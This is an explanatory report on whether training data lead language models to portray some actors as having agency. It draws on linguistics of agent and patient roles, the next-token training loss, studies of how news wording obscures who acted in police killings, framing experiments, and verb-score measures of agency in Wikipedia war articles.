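# How training data affects which actors language models treat as having agency

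## Agency, responsibility and how a model learns from text

Large language models produce text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. They learn to do this from huge collections of news reports, books, websites and forum posts. In these texts, some governments, companies and people mostly appear doing things, while others mostly appear suffering, waiting or receiving help. Linguists, psychologists and computer scientists study parts of the question of whether a model learns this pattern and then portrays the same actors as deciding, adapting or bearing blame when the facts leave the matter open.

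A model asked to describe the first day after a river floods a mid-sized town might write that the government declares an emergency, the army sends boats and officials open a school as a shelter, while the residents wait on their roofs. This account is plausible, but it is one of several ways to assign the roles, and a rather one-sided one. Scientific American's *There Goes Hurricane Florence; Here Come the Disaster Myths* describes survivors as the real first responders, because they are already there and start organising before outside help arrives. In a study of 38 landslides cited in Behavioral Scientist's *When Everything Falls Apart, Can Communities Come Together?*, neighbours found 77 percent of the people who were rescued. Officials matter too. In the Texas flood that struck Camp Mystic, one Coast Guard swimmer helped save 165 people, while counselors at a neighbouring camp got all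 400 boys there to safety, according to The Barbed Wire's *In Natural Disasters, Community Matters More Than Ever*.

A single story in which the government acts and residents do nothing is weak evidence of how a model assigns agency. The evidence is stronger if the model gives them the same roles across a thousand stories with different towns and details.

### Acting, causing and answering for it

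An actor is any person, group, state, company or machine that a text or scenario can show doing something. An actor has agency in a text when the text portrays it as choosing, starting or controlling events rather than undergoing them. Agency in this sense depends on how the text portrays the actor, so a town council that worked through the night has no agency in an article that mentions only the army.

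A text can also name people without giving them agency. *Discourse-Aware Policy Analysis with Argumentation* (2026), a study of disaster-policy documents, sorts passages by type of agency partly with word lists. One list includes "FEMA" (the US federal emergency agency) and "federal government", and another includes "residents" and "neighbors". The sentence "Residents should await instructions from FEMA" would match both lists, even though it only tells residents to wait.

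Linguists call the doer in a sentence the agent and the one who undergoes the action the patient. In 1991 David Dowty proposed treating both as matters of degree, and *On Dowty's 'Thematic Proto-roles and Argument Selection'* (Levin, 2019) sets out the properties of each. A participant is more agent-like the more of these properties the verb implies: it takes part by its own will, it is sentient or perceives, it causes an event or a change in another participant, and it moves relative to another participant. (Dowty added independent existence, with doubts.) It is more patient-like if it changes state, if another participant affects it, if it stays still while another moves, or if the event builds it up or uses it up bit by bit. For example, "assassinate" implies all the agent properties for its subject, while "see" implies that its subject is sentient but not that it acts by its own will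 or causes anything.

Dowty's rule is that the participant with the most agent properties becomes the subject of the verb. *Thematic role properties of subjects and objects* (2006) found that readers rated subjects as more agent-like than objects, which fits this rule. But grammar is only a clue to agency. In "The army evacuated the residents", the army wills the action and causes it. In "The flood tore away the bridge", the flood moves and causes the damage but doesn't will it. In "The residents waited for help", the residents are the subject but don't cause anything. "The town was evacuated", an agentless passive, leaves out the doer. Levin also reports that two other linguists, Davis and Koenig, suggest several of the agent properties might reduce to having "control over the unfolding of the situation", which is close to agency as defined above.

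Causing an outcome is different from being responsible for it. In *The Attribution of Causality*, Shaver (1985) distinguished what caused an event from whether anyone is responsible for it and who is to blame. Tornadoes cause damage and bacteria cause disease, Shaver (1985) noted in *Attributions of Responsibility*, but only persons can be responsible. A person can also cause harm without being legally responsible for it. Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013) cite a case in which police marksmen caused a barrister's death but were not legally responsible because they had acted in reasonable defence of themselves or others.

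The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* distinguishes responsibility as accountability, which is the sense meant here, from responsibility as a role or duty, a virtue, or a basic moral capacity. In the flood case, "The government is responsible for rescue" may state a duty, and someone can hold that view while describing a rescue in which no official took part.

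Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014), in *A Theory of Blame*, left the word "responsibility" out of their model because they found it "hopelessly equivocal". They instead describe the steps by which people arrive at blame, the judgement that an actor deserves moral criticism. Suppose a dam operator releases water and floods a village's fields. An observer first decides whether the operator caused the damage, then whether the operator did it intentionally. If so, the observer considers the operator's reasons, and gives little blame if the operator opened the gates to stop the dam from bursting. If the damage was an accident, the observer asks whether the operator should have prevented it and could have done so. An actor's role can supply some of the answers. Malle and colleagues give the example of dentists, whom people take to have an obligation to prevent patients' pain.

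Governments surely already have obligations of the same kind, so a model may blame a government for flood deaths because, in the model's story, the government did nothing. The government would then score high on blame but low on agency. Blame scores therefore cannot substitute for agency scores, although most experiments on models measure blame, credit and favourability. Even blame and causation may be hard to separate, since Spellman, in *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals*, replied to Malle and colleagues that the two judgements may influence each other.

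In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) tested how well 32 models reproduce such judgements. The models read short scenarios in Chinese and English and rated, on separate four-step scales, how far each person should be held responsible and how far blamed. The best model, Grok-4.3, chose the same step as two psychology experts 58 percent of the time, which is modest given that the test included only questions on which both experts agreed. Most models matched the experts more often on responsibility than on blame. The study did not measure agency. It also cannot show whether a model treats one real actor differently from another, because the people in its scenarios have invented names.

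### From counts to predictions

Pretraining is the first stage of a model's training and the one that uses the most text. The developer runs the model over a corpus, a chosen body of text, and adjusts its internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting the next token (a word or fragment of a word). The result is a base model, which continues any text it receives and has no set way of responding. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant by training it on worked examples of good answers and rewarding answers that people or automatic checks prefer. Between these two stages, a developer may add continued pretraining, which is more next-token training on chosen documents.

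Pretraining minimises a quantity called the loss:

loss = −Σ log p(word | preceding words)

A language model's training loss is the sum, over every word in the corpus, of the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that word based on the words before it. A word adds almost nothing to the loss if its probability was close to 1, and a lot if its probability was very low.

Now suppose that 100 sentences in the corpus begin "After the flood, the first boats came from". Seventy go on with the government, 20 with aid agencies and 10 with residents. Treating each continuation as a single word, the loss over these sentences is −(70 log g + 20 log a + 10 log r), where g, a and r are the model's three probabilities and must add up to 1. At the minimum the ratios 70/g, 20/a and 10/r are all equal, and since the probabilities sum to 1 the common value has to be 100. The best-fitting prediction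 is therefore 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Any other does worse, including one that errs in the direction of the majority:

| Government | Aid agencies | Residents | Loss over the 100 sentences (natural logarithms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 80.2 |
| 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 97.0 |
| 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 109.9 |

The ideal probability for a next word is the number of times the context occurs with that word, divided by the number of times the context occurs at all. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) gives this result for two possible outcomes, and Izzo (2026) gives it for any context in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) expresses it as minimising the distance between the model's probabilities and those in the data.

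This calculation doesn't take into account who actually sent the boats. If reporters mostly stood beside the army's landing stage, the model learns mostly from what they saw there. The way a program picks words can also increase the skew. A program that draws words in proportion to their probabilities will name the government about 70 times in 100, while one that always picks the most likely word will name it every time.

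### Where real models leave the counts

Izzo tested how closely base models match such counts, using the Pythia models, a research family of up to 12 billion parameters whose training text is public. Izzo measured the difference by total variation distance, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities agree and 1 when they do not overlap. (The second row of the table above is 0.2 from the counts.) For a fifth of the test contexts, the match was almost perfect, with a distance of 0.0056 or less. Many of the best matches were boilerplate (code, markup and templates) that recurs millions of times with one possible ending.

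Most of the worst matches came from contexts that occur once or twice in the corpus. In these, the model does not memorise the single ending it saw but spreads probability across several endings, based on similar text. Because of this generalisation, what a model predicts about floods may depend a good deal on what it read about earthquakes, strikes or wars. Izzo also found that the models fitted some very frequent contexts badly, and these tended to be open ones, with many real possibilities for what comes next. Among frequent contexts in the 12-billion-parameter model, the correlation between openness and misfit was 0.81. "Who came to help?" is also an open question, but Izzo's published examples are short scraps of code and markup, far more open than the toy case, and the models fitted longer contexts better. All these models are also much smaller than today's leading ones.

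Before training, developers filter out duplicates, spam and pages that look low-quality, which changes the counts. If the filter removes a larger share of village message boards than of government press releases, a pattern that appears in 70 of 100 cases on the web may appear in 85 of 100 in the corpus. A count made on the open web would then be inaccurate for the text the model was trained on.

During training, a model continues sentences that people wrote, but when it writes a story, it continues its own. *Matching Features, Not Tokens* (2026) points out that a model can therefore match the data word by word and still drift from it over a whole passage. For example, once the model has written that the army is in charge, it writes each later sentence as a continuation of that story.

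Post-training then adjusts these probabilities. In the simplified version that *Learning Representations through Token Prediction* (2026) analyses, training aims for a high reward while keeping the model close to where it started. As a result, each word's old probability is multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward, and the results are scaled to sum to 1. If the reward triples the weight of "residents" in the toy example, the probabilities become roughly 0.58, 0.17 and 0.25, so the government is still the most likely actor. An actor that the base model rarely mentions needs a very large reward to appear at all, so pretraining can still affect the finished assistant even when post-training pushes the other way.

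### Can models tell agent from patient?

All of this assumes that models register who does what. Tjuatja, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested that in *Syntax and Semantics Meet in the "Middle"* with pairs such as "This author writes easily" and "This passage writes easily". The grammar is identical, but the author does the writing and the passage is written. They asked versions of BLOOM, GPT-2 and GPT-3 to label nouns as agent or patient, first alone and then in sentences.

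GPT-3's text-davinci-003 did far better than the other models. For 233 nouns without context, its labels correlated at 0.94 with people's ratings of how likely each noun was to be an agent, close to the 0.97 correlation between two groups of raters. The other models' correlations ranged from 0.02 to 0.65. In the ambiguous sentences, more than half of the models did worse than a program that always gives the more common answer. When grammar determined the roles, as in "Something writes this author easily", text-davinci-003 was right about 99 percent of the time. When it made mistakes in the ambiguous sentences, it nearly always labeled patients as agents, often with vehicles ("This jet flies smoothly").

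Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, reached a less favourable conclusion after examining the internal representations of four models trained only to predict words. In these representations, "The lawyer saved the author" was closer to "The author saved the lawyer" than to "The author was saved by the lawyer", whereas people judged the sentences with the same meaning to be more similar. Some attention heads, the components that relate words to one another, did track the roles, so the information was present but had little influence. Both studies used models that are now several generations old and measured how well they understood grammatical roles for nouns like "author" and "lawyer". Neither tested whether a model is more likely to present one government or community as the one acting than another.

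### Three claims, three kinds of evidence

The claim that training data make a model treat some actors as having agency implies that the corpus is skewed, that the model is skewed, and that the skew in the corpus caused the skew in the model. People often assert all three with evidence for only one.

Researchers can measure skew in the corpus by counting, but they need to count more than names. One tool is the connotation frame, which scores a verb for the power, agency or sentiment it implies for its subject and object. Measuring skew in the model requires a test on the model itself, such as an actor swap, which exchanges the names in a scenario and keeps every other fact fixed. Both measurements also need a baseline, and equal treatment and the historical record can give different baselines.

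Finding both skews does not establish the cause. For example, Tjuatja and colleagues found that how often a noun served as subject in a large collection of books correlated at 0.73 with the labels of text-davinci-003. But that collection was a separate source of word counts, not the model's own training corpus, and they left open which features of the training had produced the result. In the flood case, there are clear alternatives to the corpus as an explanation. Post-training may have taught the assistant to tell people in danger to call the emergency services and stay put, and this may have carried over into its stories. Or the state may really run most rescues in the country in question, in which case the news reports and the model's answer agree because both are right.

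The direct way to settle this is to change only the text. Researchers could train one model on the 70, 20 and 10 sentences and a second on a corpus where the government has 40, aid agencies 20 and residents 40, keeping the architecture, other documents and later training the same. They would need to repeat both runs, because two models trained on identical text will differ by chance. If the residents start launching boats in the second model's stories, the sentences caused the change, but if they stay on their roofs in both models' stories, the cause is something else.

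## How news reports name or hide the one who acted

Suppose a police officer shoots and kills a man. A reporter has at least five ways to word this, and all but the plainest make the officer's role less clear.

| Construction | Example | What drops out |
|---|---|---|
| Active | A police officer killed a man. | Nothing |
| Passive with the doer named | A man was killed by a police officer. | Nothing, but the officer moves to the end |
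| Agentless passive | A man was killed. | The officer |
| Nominalisation | There was an officer-involved shooting. | Who fired, who was hit and whether anyone died |
| Intransitive verb | A man died. | The officer and the killing |

A nominalisation, which turns a verb into a noun, can hide who acted. "Officer-involved shooting" mentions an officer, but it would also fit if someone had shot the officer. The passive "A man was killed" still implies a killer, and the reporter could add "by an officer". An intransitive verb, which takes no object, doesn't allow that addition. "A man died by an officer" is ungrammatical, and "A man died" would be equally true of a heart attack.

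This list comes from *Officer-Involved* (Moreno-Medina, Ouss and colleagues, 2025), a study of American news about police killings. The study ranks the constructions by how clearly each shows who caused what: active, passive, nominalisation, agentless passive, intransitive. Reporters often combine them, as in "A man died in an officer-involved shooting". The dead man is the subject in the last row of the table, like the residents waiting for help in the flood, so a count of grammatical subjects would include him among those who acted.

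News reports can leave out the actor for reasons other than hiding them. Reporters often don't know who fired, and Bohner (2001) mentions that agentless passives can also make a view sound universal ("it is widely understood that"). A raw count of missing actors therefore means little unless it is compared with the count for similar events that have a different kind of actor.

### Police killings and other killings on television

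For that comparison, Moreno-Medina and colleagues matched captions from US television news from 2013 to 2019 to databases of deaths. This gave them 192,944 stories about 5,759 fatal police shootings and 7,943 gun homicides by civilians. They kept a civilian homicide only if the suspect was known and named in the story, so that the reporter could have written "X killed Y" in both kinds of story. They then used software to identify which words referred to the same person and who did what to whom, and to sort the 466,636 sentences about the deaths by grammatical construction.

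At least one of the four obscuring constructions appeared in 36 percent of sentences about police killings and 29 percent of those about civilian killings. Within the same station, and controlling for the victim's age, sex and race, the gap was 7.4 percentage points, or about 25 percent. In opening sentences, it was 12 points, or about 40 percent.

The rule about the suspect's name could have skewed the comparison, because sentences that name a suspect are more likely to be active. But the gap stayed the same when those sentences were excluded. It also held when every victim had equal weight, so a few famous cases did not produce it. About 49,000 newspaper stories showed much the same pattern, except that nominalisations were more common there for civilian killings.

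The 25 percent figure includes sentences like "A man was killed by a police officer," which is a rather broad use of "obscuring." For sentences that leave out the doer, through an agentless passive or an intransitive verb, the gap was 3.4 points, so more than half of the overall gap comes from milder forms of obscuring. Opening sentences left out the doer more often, and this accounted for 7.1 of the 12 points.

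### What readers make of the wording

The milder forms of hiding the actor may not matter much to readers. Moreno-Medina and colleagues gave 2,402 American adults a short account of a real police killing, with the identifying details removed. Depending on the version, the headline said that an officer killed a man, that a man "was killed by a police officer", that he "was killed in an officer-involved shooting", or that he "died in an officer-involved shooting". Some participants also read that the man was reportedly armed.

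The plain passive made no significant difference to how people judged the officer. The two versions without an explicit doer lowered the share of people who held the officer morally responsible by 9 percentage points (13 percent). They also lowered support for penalties from the police department by 7 percent and for legal penalties by 8 percent.

At the end, participants retold the story in their own words. Of those who had read the active version, 92 percent wrote that an officer had shot or killed someone. The share was almost the same for the agentless passive and 16 points lower for the version that used "died". So most readers of the agentless passive still understood that the officer had fired, but they held the officer less responsible than readers of the active version did.

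The grammar of the version participants were given also affected how they retold the killing. After the active version, 73 percent used the active voice. The share was 14 points lower after the plain passive, 27 points lower after the agentless passive and 35 points lower after "died".

The researchers had expected wording to matter most when the story mentioned no weapon, because a weapon already gives readers a reason to excuse the officer. Mentioning a weapon lowered the share of readers who held the officer responsible by 9 percentage points, as much as removing the doer did. All 15 estimated effects of wording were larger without a weapon, but the differences between the armed and unarmed versions were not statistically significant, so the experiment only weakly supports this explanation.

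The evidence outside the experiment is weaker. In a national survey, people supported police funding slightly more just after local coverage with more obscuring language. The article reports a rise of 9.5 percent for each 10 points of such language, but the coefficient in its table is 0.034 on a five-point scale with an average of 3.59, a rise of less than 1 percent. The researchers also did not know whether the people surveyed had watched the news.

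### Napkins, replications and a problem of direction

Psychologists had found similar effects with accidents. In *How much for a transitive?*, Fausey and Boroditsky (2010) told 236 students about a Mrs. Smith, who starts a fire in a restaurant. In one version she "ignited the napkin", and in the other the napkin "had ignited". After the first version, students rated her blame at 4.83 out of 7 and wanted her to pay $935 of the $1,500 damage. After the second, they rated it at 4.01 and wanted her to pay $689. In a second study, participants also learned how much blame an independent panel had given her, and the wording still changed the amount they wanted her to pay by $153.

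A third study used a widely known event, the 2004 Super Bowl show at which Justin Timberlake exposed Janet Jackson's breast. Participants assigned Timberlake 39 percent of the blame if they read that he tore the costume and 30 percent if they read that the costume tore. The effect appeared even among those who watched the video. These experiments, in which participants judged blame and financial liability, compared transitive verbs with intransitive ones. Fausey and Boroditsky call the transitive sentences "agentive" and point out that this contrast differs from the one between active and passive.

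The napkin result has held up fairly well in English. Tonković, Vlašiček and Dumančić (2022), in *Preregistered direct replication of the linguistic frame effect on perceived blame*, repeated the first two studies with a large sample of Americans and found the same effects. Among Croatian students reading in Croatian, they found a smaller effect on blame and none on the payment. This difference may be due to the language or to the participants, since one group was made up of students and the other of US residents. A conference poster by Sudo, Durant and colleagues (2019), *'he Ignited the Napkin' Versus 'the Napkin Ignited'*, also reports the effect among American undergraduates. The race of the person who caused the accident also mattered, but it did not change the effect of the wording.

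The evidence on the plain passive is weaker. Henley, Miller and Beazley (1995), in *Syntax, Semantics, and Sexual Violence*, classified 1,501 verbs from news stories and found more passives for rape and murder than for comparison verbs. A follow-up suggested that the verbs' negative meaning could explain this. They then had 54 students read mock news reports. After reading passive reports of violence against women, men, but not women, saw less harm to the victim and held the perpetrator less responsible. Both sexes became more accepting of such violence. The difference between men and women could easily be chance in a sample this small, and the much larger police experiment found no significant effect of the plain passive. In Italy, Meluzzi et al. (2021) tested 274 readers of a report on gender-based violence and found that passive and nominal constructions could make the perpetrator seem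 less responsible.

Claims about the effects of small wording changes call for some caution. In a review of research on framing, Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) recount a well-known experiment in which 96 percent of people asked about being "a voter" went on to vote, compared with 82 percent of those asked about whether "to vote". Other researchers later failed to replicate the result. According to the review, wording can have an effect because a sentence gives only an outline of an event and readers fill in the rest from what they already know, so a different outline can lead them to imagine a different event.

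Judgements about blame may also affect wording. In the records of London's Old Bailey court from 1674 to 1913, Fausey and Boroditsky found guilty verdicts in 65 percent of killing cases whose records used "killed" and in 56 percent of those that used "died". The verb may have swayed the court, or people may have said "killed" when the guilt was plain. In *Does Linguistic Behavior Influence Blame and Punishment?*, people who watched an event and thought its outcome intentional were more likely to describe it with transitive verbs. *The impact of the #MeToo movement on language at court* describes a similar study, in which people who used mostly passives to describe a filmed rape also tended to hold the victim more responsible.

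In *Assessing Cognitive Linguistic Influences in the Assignment of Blame*, Zhou, Smith and Lee examined over 22,000 posts on a forum where people describe a conflict and readers judge whether the writer was in the wrong. How often writers used the passive voice about themselves differed with the verdict they received. That could mean that the passive sways readers, or that people write differently when they have something to hide. A grammatical skew in a corpus may therefore reflect what writers believed about an event, and some of those beliefs were correct.

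### Which reports lose the doer

In the television data, Moreno-Medina and colleagues checked whether reports hid the doer most often where the experiment suggested this would most help the police. Obscuring language was 13 points more common for police killings than for civilian killings when the victim had no reported weapon, and 5.8 points more common when the victim was reportedly armed. It was also more common when body-camera footage existed or the victim had not been fleeing. This looks strategic, but the cases may differ in other ways. For example, a killing of an unarmed man is more likely to end in court, and a cautious newsroom might avoid saying who killed whom until it does.

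Political leaning did not explain the pattern. The gap was no larger in Republican areas, at stations owned by the conservative Sinclair group or on channels with conservative audiences. Police statements may explain it better. The researchers compared the police account with the television coverage for 60 deaths in six cities. When the share of sentences that left out the doer was 10 percentage points higher in the police account, it was about 2 points higher in the coverage, and the link was stronger at local stations. The sample is small, and an unclear event could make both the police and the reporters vague. Still, if newsrooms copy police statements, a single statement that leaves out the doer can lead dozens of stories to do the same.

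Ziems and Yang (2021), in *To Protect and To Serve?*, found a political difference in how often news reports leave out who acted. They collected about 82,000 online articles on police killings and compared 1,090 from liberal outlets with 1,002 from conservative ones. Relative to article length, agentless passives about the victim, which don't name who acted, were 61 percent more frequent in the conservative articles. This was partly because conservative articles mentioned the victim more. Per mention of the victim, the difference was 39 percent, and 22 percent for violent verbs such as "kill" and "shoot".

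The two findings are compatible. Conservative outlets may use more agentless passives about everyone, which Ziems and Yang could not rule out because they compared outlets with each other and had no civilian killings as a baseline. Moreno-Medina and colleagues isolated the effect of the actor by measuring how much each station's wording changed when the killer was an officer rather than a civilian, and that change was similar across the political spectrum.

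The outlets also chose different facts. Conservative outlets described the victim as armed in 59 percent of their articles, compared with 44 percent for liberal outlets. Conservative outlets also described the victim as attacking someone more often (54 percent to 37) but mentioned the victim's race less often (21 percent to 43). They covered more cases with armed victims, but the differences grew when Ziems and Yang compared only cases in which the detail was true. "The man attacked the officer" gives the victim agency in an active sentence, so counting passives would not detect it.

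When both sides in a war carry out attacks, coverage can differ in which side it presents as the attacker. Kaur and Arora (2025), in *Beyond the Battlefield*, gathered about 22,000 English-language articles on Israel and Palestine, published between October 2023 and February 2024 by American, British and Middle Eastern outlets, excluding Israeli and Palestinian ones. A program labelled the roles in each described event, such as the assailant and the victim of an attack. In American and British coverage, terms for Hamas filled the assailant's role more often than terms for Israel, while in Middle Eastern coverage the reverse was true. In a smaller sample, a language model picked out passages that portrayed someone as a victim. Palestinians were prominent in the passages from Middle Eastern outlets, while Israeli citizens, hostages and the Jewish community were prominent in those from Western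 outlets.

Of these studies, Kaur and Arora's comes closest to measuring agency, since it counts who is shown attacking. But it did not control for which events each outlet covered. The period begins with the Hamas attack of 7 October and continues through months of Israeli bombardment, so an outlet that wrote more about the Hamas attack would name Hamas more often even if every outlet described each event identically. Another weakness is that Kaur and Arora used a language model to look for bias, although they acknowledge that such models carry biases from their own training.

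### One man with a knife, or a police department

A report can name the doer in every sentence and still leave out an important actor. "An officer shot a man who was holding a knife" mentions everyone at the scene but not the department that trained the officer or the clinic that had turned the man away.

The political scientist Shanto Iyengar called the two sides of this difference episodic and thematic news in *Is Anyone Responsible?* (1991), and those are now the usual names. Episodic news presents an issue through a particular event or person, such as a family that has lost its home, while thematic news presents it through trends, policies and conditions, such as rents and benefits. In Iyengar's experiments, people who watched episodic reports were more inclined to hold individuals responsible, and those who watched thematic reports were more inclined to hold society or government responsible,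 although the effect varied with the issue. Iyengar too measured responsibility, but the two kinds of news also differ in which actors appear. Episodic news mostly shows people doing things and leaves institutions in the background.

Ziems and Yang counted articles that mention other police shootings or the national scale of the problem, a category close to thematic news. These made up 43 percent of the liberal articles and 29 percent of the conservative ones. The share also changed over time, rising most around the killings of Alton Sterling and Philando Castile in 2016. A model trained on news up to 2013 would thus learn a rather different pattern of who appears in stories about police killings than one trained on news up to 2020.

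### From news reports to models

None of these studies tested whether language models show the same patterns. Kaur and Arora connect their findings to models in their discussion, where they cite other work for the claim that models amplify the biases of their training text. The experiments show how wording affects people, and the counts describe text that a model may or may not have read. Television captions from a commercial archive are a less likely source of training data than newspaper websites. Any large corpus also contains court judgments, forum arguments and Wikipedia articles about wars, in which the doers may appear more or less often than in news reports.

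Even if a developer trained on these stories, the number of stories about each event would affect the result. Television covered the average police killing in 56 stories and the average civilian killing in 19. The training loss adds up over words, so the 56 stories count for more than the 19 unless the developer's filter removes near-copies. A police statement that many stations repeat might therefore affect the model a lot or hardly at all, depending on the filter.

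The effect would also be hard to detect. A model that matched the television data would use an obscuring construction in 36 percent of its sentences about police killings and 29 percent of those about other killings. A tester would need about 700 independent sentences of each kind to have an 80 percent chance of detecting this gap at the usual 5 percent significance level.

Researchers could give a model the two stories about Mrs. Smith and ask how much she should pay. Different answers would show that the wording of a prompt affects the model, as it affects people, but they would not show what the model had learned about restaurant guests, let alone police officers, from years of news coverage.

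The television findings suggest that a model might leave officers out of its sentences when they kill someone. They don't imply that it would treat police as passive in general, since police in news reports arrest, chase and rescue people all the time. A tester could give a model facts that make clear who fired in a fatal police shooting, have it write about the death, and then ask it who fired. If the model writes that a man "died in an officer-involved shooting" but answers that the officer shot him, it has picked up the wording of news reports but can still identify who acted, as most people in the experiment could. If it answers that nobody knows, despite the facts in the prompt, it has also failed to treat the officer as the one who acted.

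## Measuring who acts in a body of text

To measure agency across thousands of documents, researchers score each verb and then work out which actors go with which verbs. Counting passives would miss the difference between "The residents waited" and "The residents launched a boat", because both sentences are active and have the same subject, and the difference is in the verb.

### From sentences to an average

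The procedure has five steps:

1. Find the words that refer to people, groups or states.
2. Link the different names for one actor, so that "the army", "the soldiers" and "they" count together.
3. Break each sentence into subject, verb and object.
4. Look up the verb in a list that gives scores of +1, 0 or −1 for power and for agency.
5. Average the scores of each actor.

*Riveter*, a program by Antoniak and colleagues (2023), carries out all five. It uses the power and agency scores that Sap, Prasetio and colleagues (2017) collected for *Connotation Frames of Power and Agency in Modern Films*.

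In that list, a verb's agency score describes only its subject. It is high if the verb suggests that the subject makes decisions and moves events forward. The power score compares the subject with the object. "The residents implored the army to send boats" gives the army +1 for power and the residents −1, because people implore those who have authority over them. Replacing "implored" with "demanded" reverses these scores. A subject can also have high agency but less power than the object, as in "She amuses him", an example from *Contextual Affective Analysis* (2019).

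Four sentences about the flood show how agency is calculated. The scores for "wait" and "slice" follow examples in Sap and colleagues. The scores for "develop" and "need" come from two studies that use the same list, *A Framework for the Computational Linguistic Analysis of Dehumanization* (2020) and *The blame game* (2023).

| Sentence | Actor | Agency score |
|---|---|---|
| The army developed a rescue plan. | Army | +1 |
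| The residents waited on their roofs. | Residents | −1 |
| They needed boats. | Residents | −1 |
| At dawn, they sliced a raft free. | Residents | +1 |

The army's mean is +1 and the residents' mean is (−1 − 1 + 1)/3 = −0.33, so the army leads by 1.33. Yet the army has only made a plan, while the residents have obtained a raft. The army scores higher because it appears once, with an active verb, whereas two of the residents' three verbs describe their predicament. The result also depends on the second step. If the program fails to connect "they" with the residents, their only score is the −1 for waiting, and the gap grows to 2.

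### How people scored the verbs

Connotation frames began as a measure of sympathy and harm. For *Connotation Frames*, Rashkin, Singh and Choi (2015) had crowd workers read short sentences containing 1,000 common verbs. They judged whether the writer seemed to favour the subject or the object, whether the event was good or bad for each, whether each seemed valuable and how each probably felt. By these scores, a writer who uses "suffer" tends to sympathise with the person who suffers. That person scores well on sympathy without doing anything, so a study that reports only these older scores has measured favourability rather than agency.

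Sap and colleagues then added power and agency. Three crowd workers rated the agency of each of 2,000 verbs as high, moderate or low, using bare sentences such as "X rescued Y". Any two workers chose the same level only 51 percent of the time, but agreement rises to 94 percent if "moderate" counts as agreeing with both "high" and "low". A single verb's score is therefore unreliable, and the method depends on averaging over many verbs.

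The list also has far more high-agency verbs (about 78 percent) than low-agency ones (11 percent), so the average verb scores roughly +0.7. An actor with a mean of +0.3 is therefore below the list's average, even though its score is positive. Scores also depend on the kind of text. Sap and colleagues point out that plot summaries favour active verbs, so even Cinderella has few low-agency ones. A score of +0.3 therefore means something different in a plot summary than in a news report, and it is safer to compare two actors within one kind of text.

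The agency scores were tested on about 21,000 characters from 772 film scripts. Characters with more high-agency verbs were much less likely to be women. For each standard deviation increase in a character's score, the odds that the character was a woman fell by about 61 percent. These scores measure agency as this report uses the term, but the characters are fictional, so there is no historical record to compare them with. A gap between real people or groups is harder to interpret.

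### Twenty accounts of the same wars

Wikipedia is a good test case because separate groups of editors write about the same events in different languages. Xia and Gomez-Zara (2026), in *Framing War Across Languages*, collected 16,058 articles from 20 language editions about 2,542 battles in 158 wars since 1900. They left out wars in which opposing sides shared an official language, so that each edition could belong to at most one side. They translated the articles into English and analyzed them with an adapted version of Riveter.

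The researchers linked each person, place and army unit to a country to determine which side it was on. In the Japanese edition, for example, a Japanese general counts as "self" and the general's opponent as "enemy". For each battle in each edition, the researchers averaged each group's scores and then tested whether one group tended to score higher.

Agency differed significantly between the two sides in seven editions. The English, Hebrew, Japanese and Russian editions gave their own side more agency than the enemy, while the Arabic, Ukrainian and Vietnamese editions gave it less. Power followed the same pattern, except that the English edition showed no significant difference. The other 13 editions showed no significant differences. Xia and Gomez-Zara also found no significant differences between a country's allies and its enemies, although they had fewer battles for that test.

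The editions also differed in the topics of sentences that scored the home side high or low. In the Arabic, Ukrainian and Vietnamese editions, sentences that gave the home side more power or agency were often about resisting, defending and protecting, while those that gave it less were about failing or being unable to do something. In the Japanese, Hebrew and Russian editions, the low-scoring sentences were mostly about casualties.

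Wikipedia editions whose countries took no part in a war described it in much the same way, with similarity between pairs ranging from 0.7 to 0.9, where 1 means identical. This measure combines the agency, power and sentiment scores with information on which actors appear together, so some of the agreement may only mean that every edition mentions the same two armies. Some may also come from editors translating articles from one edition to another. Even so, the result makes it less likely that editions differ simply because Arabic or Japanese verbs become more or less active when translated into English, since that should also produce differences in articles about wars their countries did not fight in.

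### Winning a battle and being shown to act

A winning army usually attacks, captures and advances more than its opponent, and an accurate article will mention this. Wording could therefore differ between editions because their countries fought different wars. Xia and Gomez-Zara checked this by ranking the 20 editions by the share of battles their side had won and by the agency gap, which is the home side's average agency minus the enemy's. The two rankings correlated at 0.92. The Japanese edition's side won 61 percent of its battles, compared with 31 percent for the Arabic edition's side and 32 percent for the Vietnamese edition's.

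This high correlation does not settle whether the agency gap reflects the historical record, because it compares only 20 averages and countries that win often may differ in other ways. One score for national culture, a preference for long-term planning, also correlated with the agency gap, at 0.68.

Xia and Gomez-Zara therefore also ran a regression on individual articles, which estimates the effect of language among battles with the same result. It also controls for how people edited the article, such as how often they reversed each other's changes. Winning instead of losing raised the agency gap by 0.20. These are the differences that remained between the English edition and the other six:

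| Edition | Agency of own side compared with enemy | Agency gap relative to English, same battle result |
|---|---|---|
| English | Higher | 0 (baseline) |
| Japanese | Higher | +0.17 |
| Hebrew | Higher | +0.14 |
| Russian | Higher | +0.10 |
| Ukrainian | Lower | −0.18 |
| Arabic | Lower | −0.20 |
| Vietnamese | Lower | −0.26 |

The Japanese and Arabic editions are thus 0.36 apart even when the battles ended the same way. Their win rates differ by 30 percentage points, which would add only 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.06 to the gap if each extra win replaced a loss. On these figures, individual battle outcomes explain about a seventh of the difference between the two editions, surprisingly little given the correlation of 0.92.

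One explanation is that the editors have different habits. Japanese editors may prefer to write about what their side did, and Arabic editors about what others did to theirs. Another is that the regression accounts for who won but not for who attacked, who had more troops or whose country the armies were fighting in. Much of Vietnam's fighting since 1900 took place in Vietnam, against foreign armies. Even when Vietnam won a defensive battle, it is correct to write that Vietnam defended and its opponent attacked. The data so far fit both explanations.

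The regression, which uses language, outcome and editing behaviour, also explains only 16 percent of the variation in the agency gap between articles. The typical error of its predictions is 0.54, about twice the largest difference in the table. This doesn't refute the differences between averages, but someone who knows an article's language and who won the battle still knows little about how that article divides up agency. Some of the unexplained variation is probably noise, because a short article may contain only a few verbs with scores.

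There is also a small circularity, since the record of who won comes from English Wikipedia, one of the editions under comparison.

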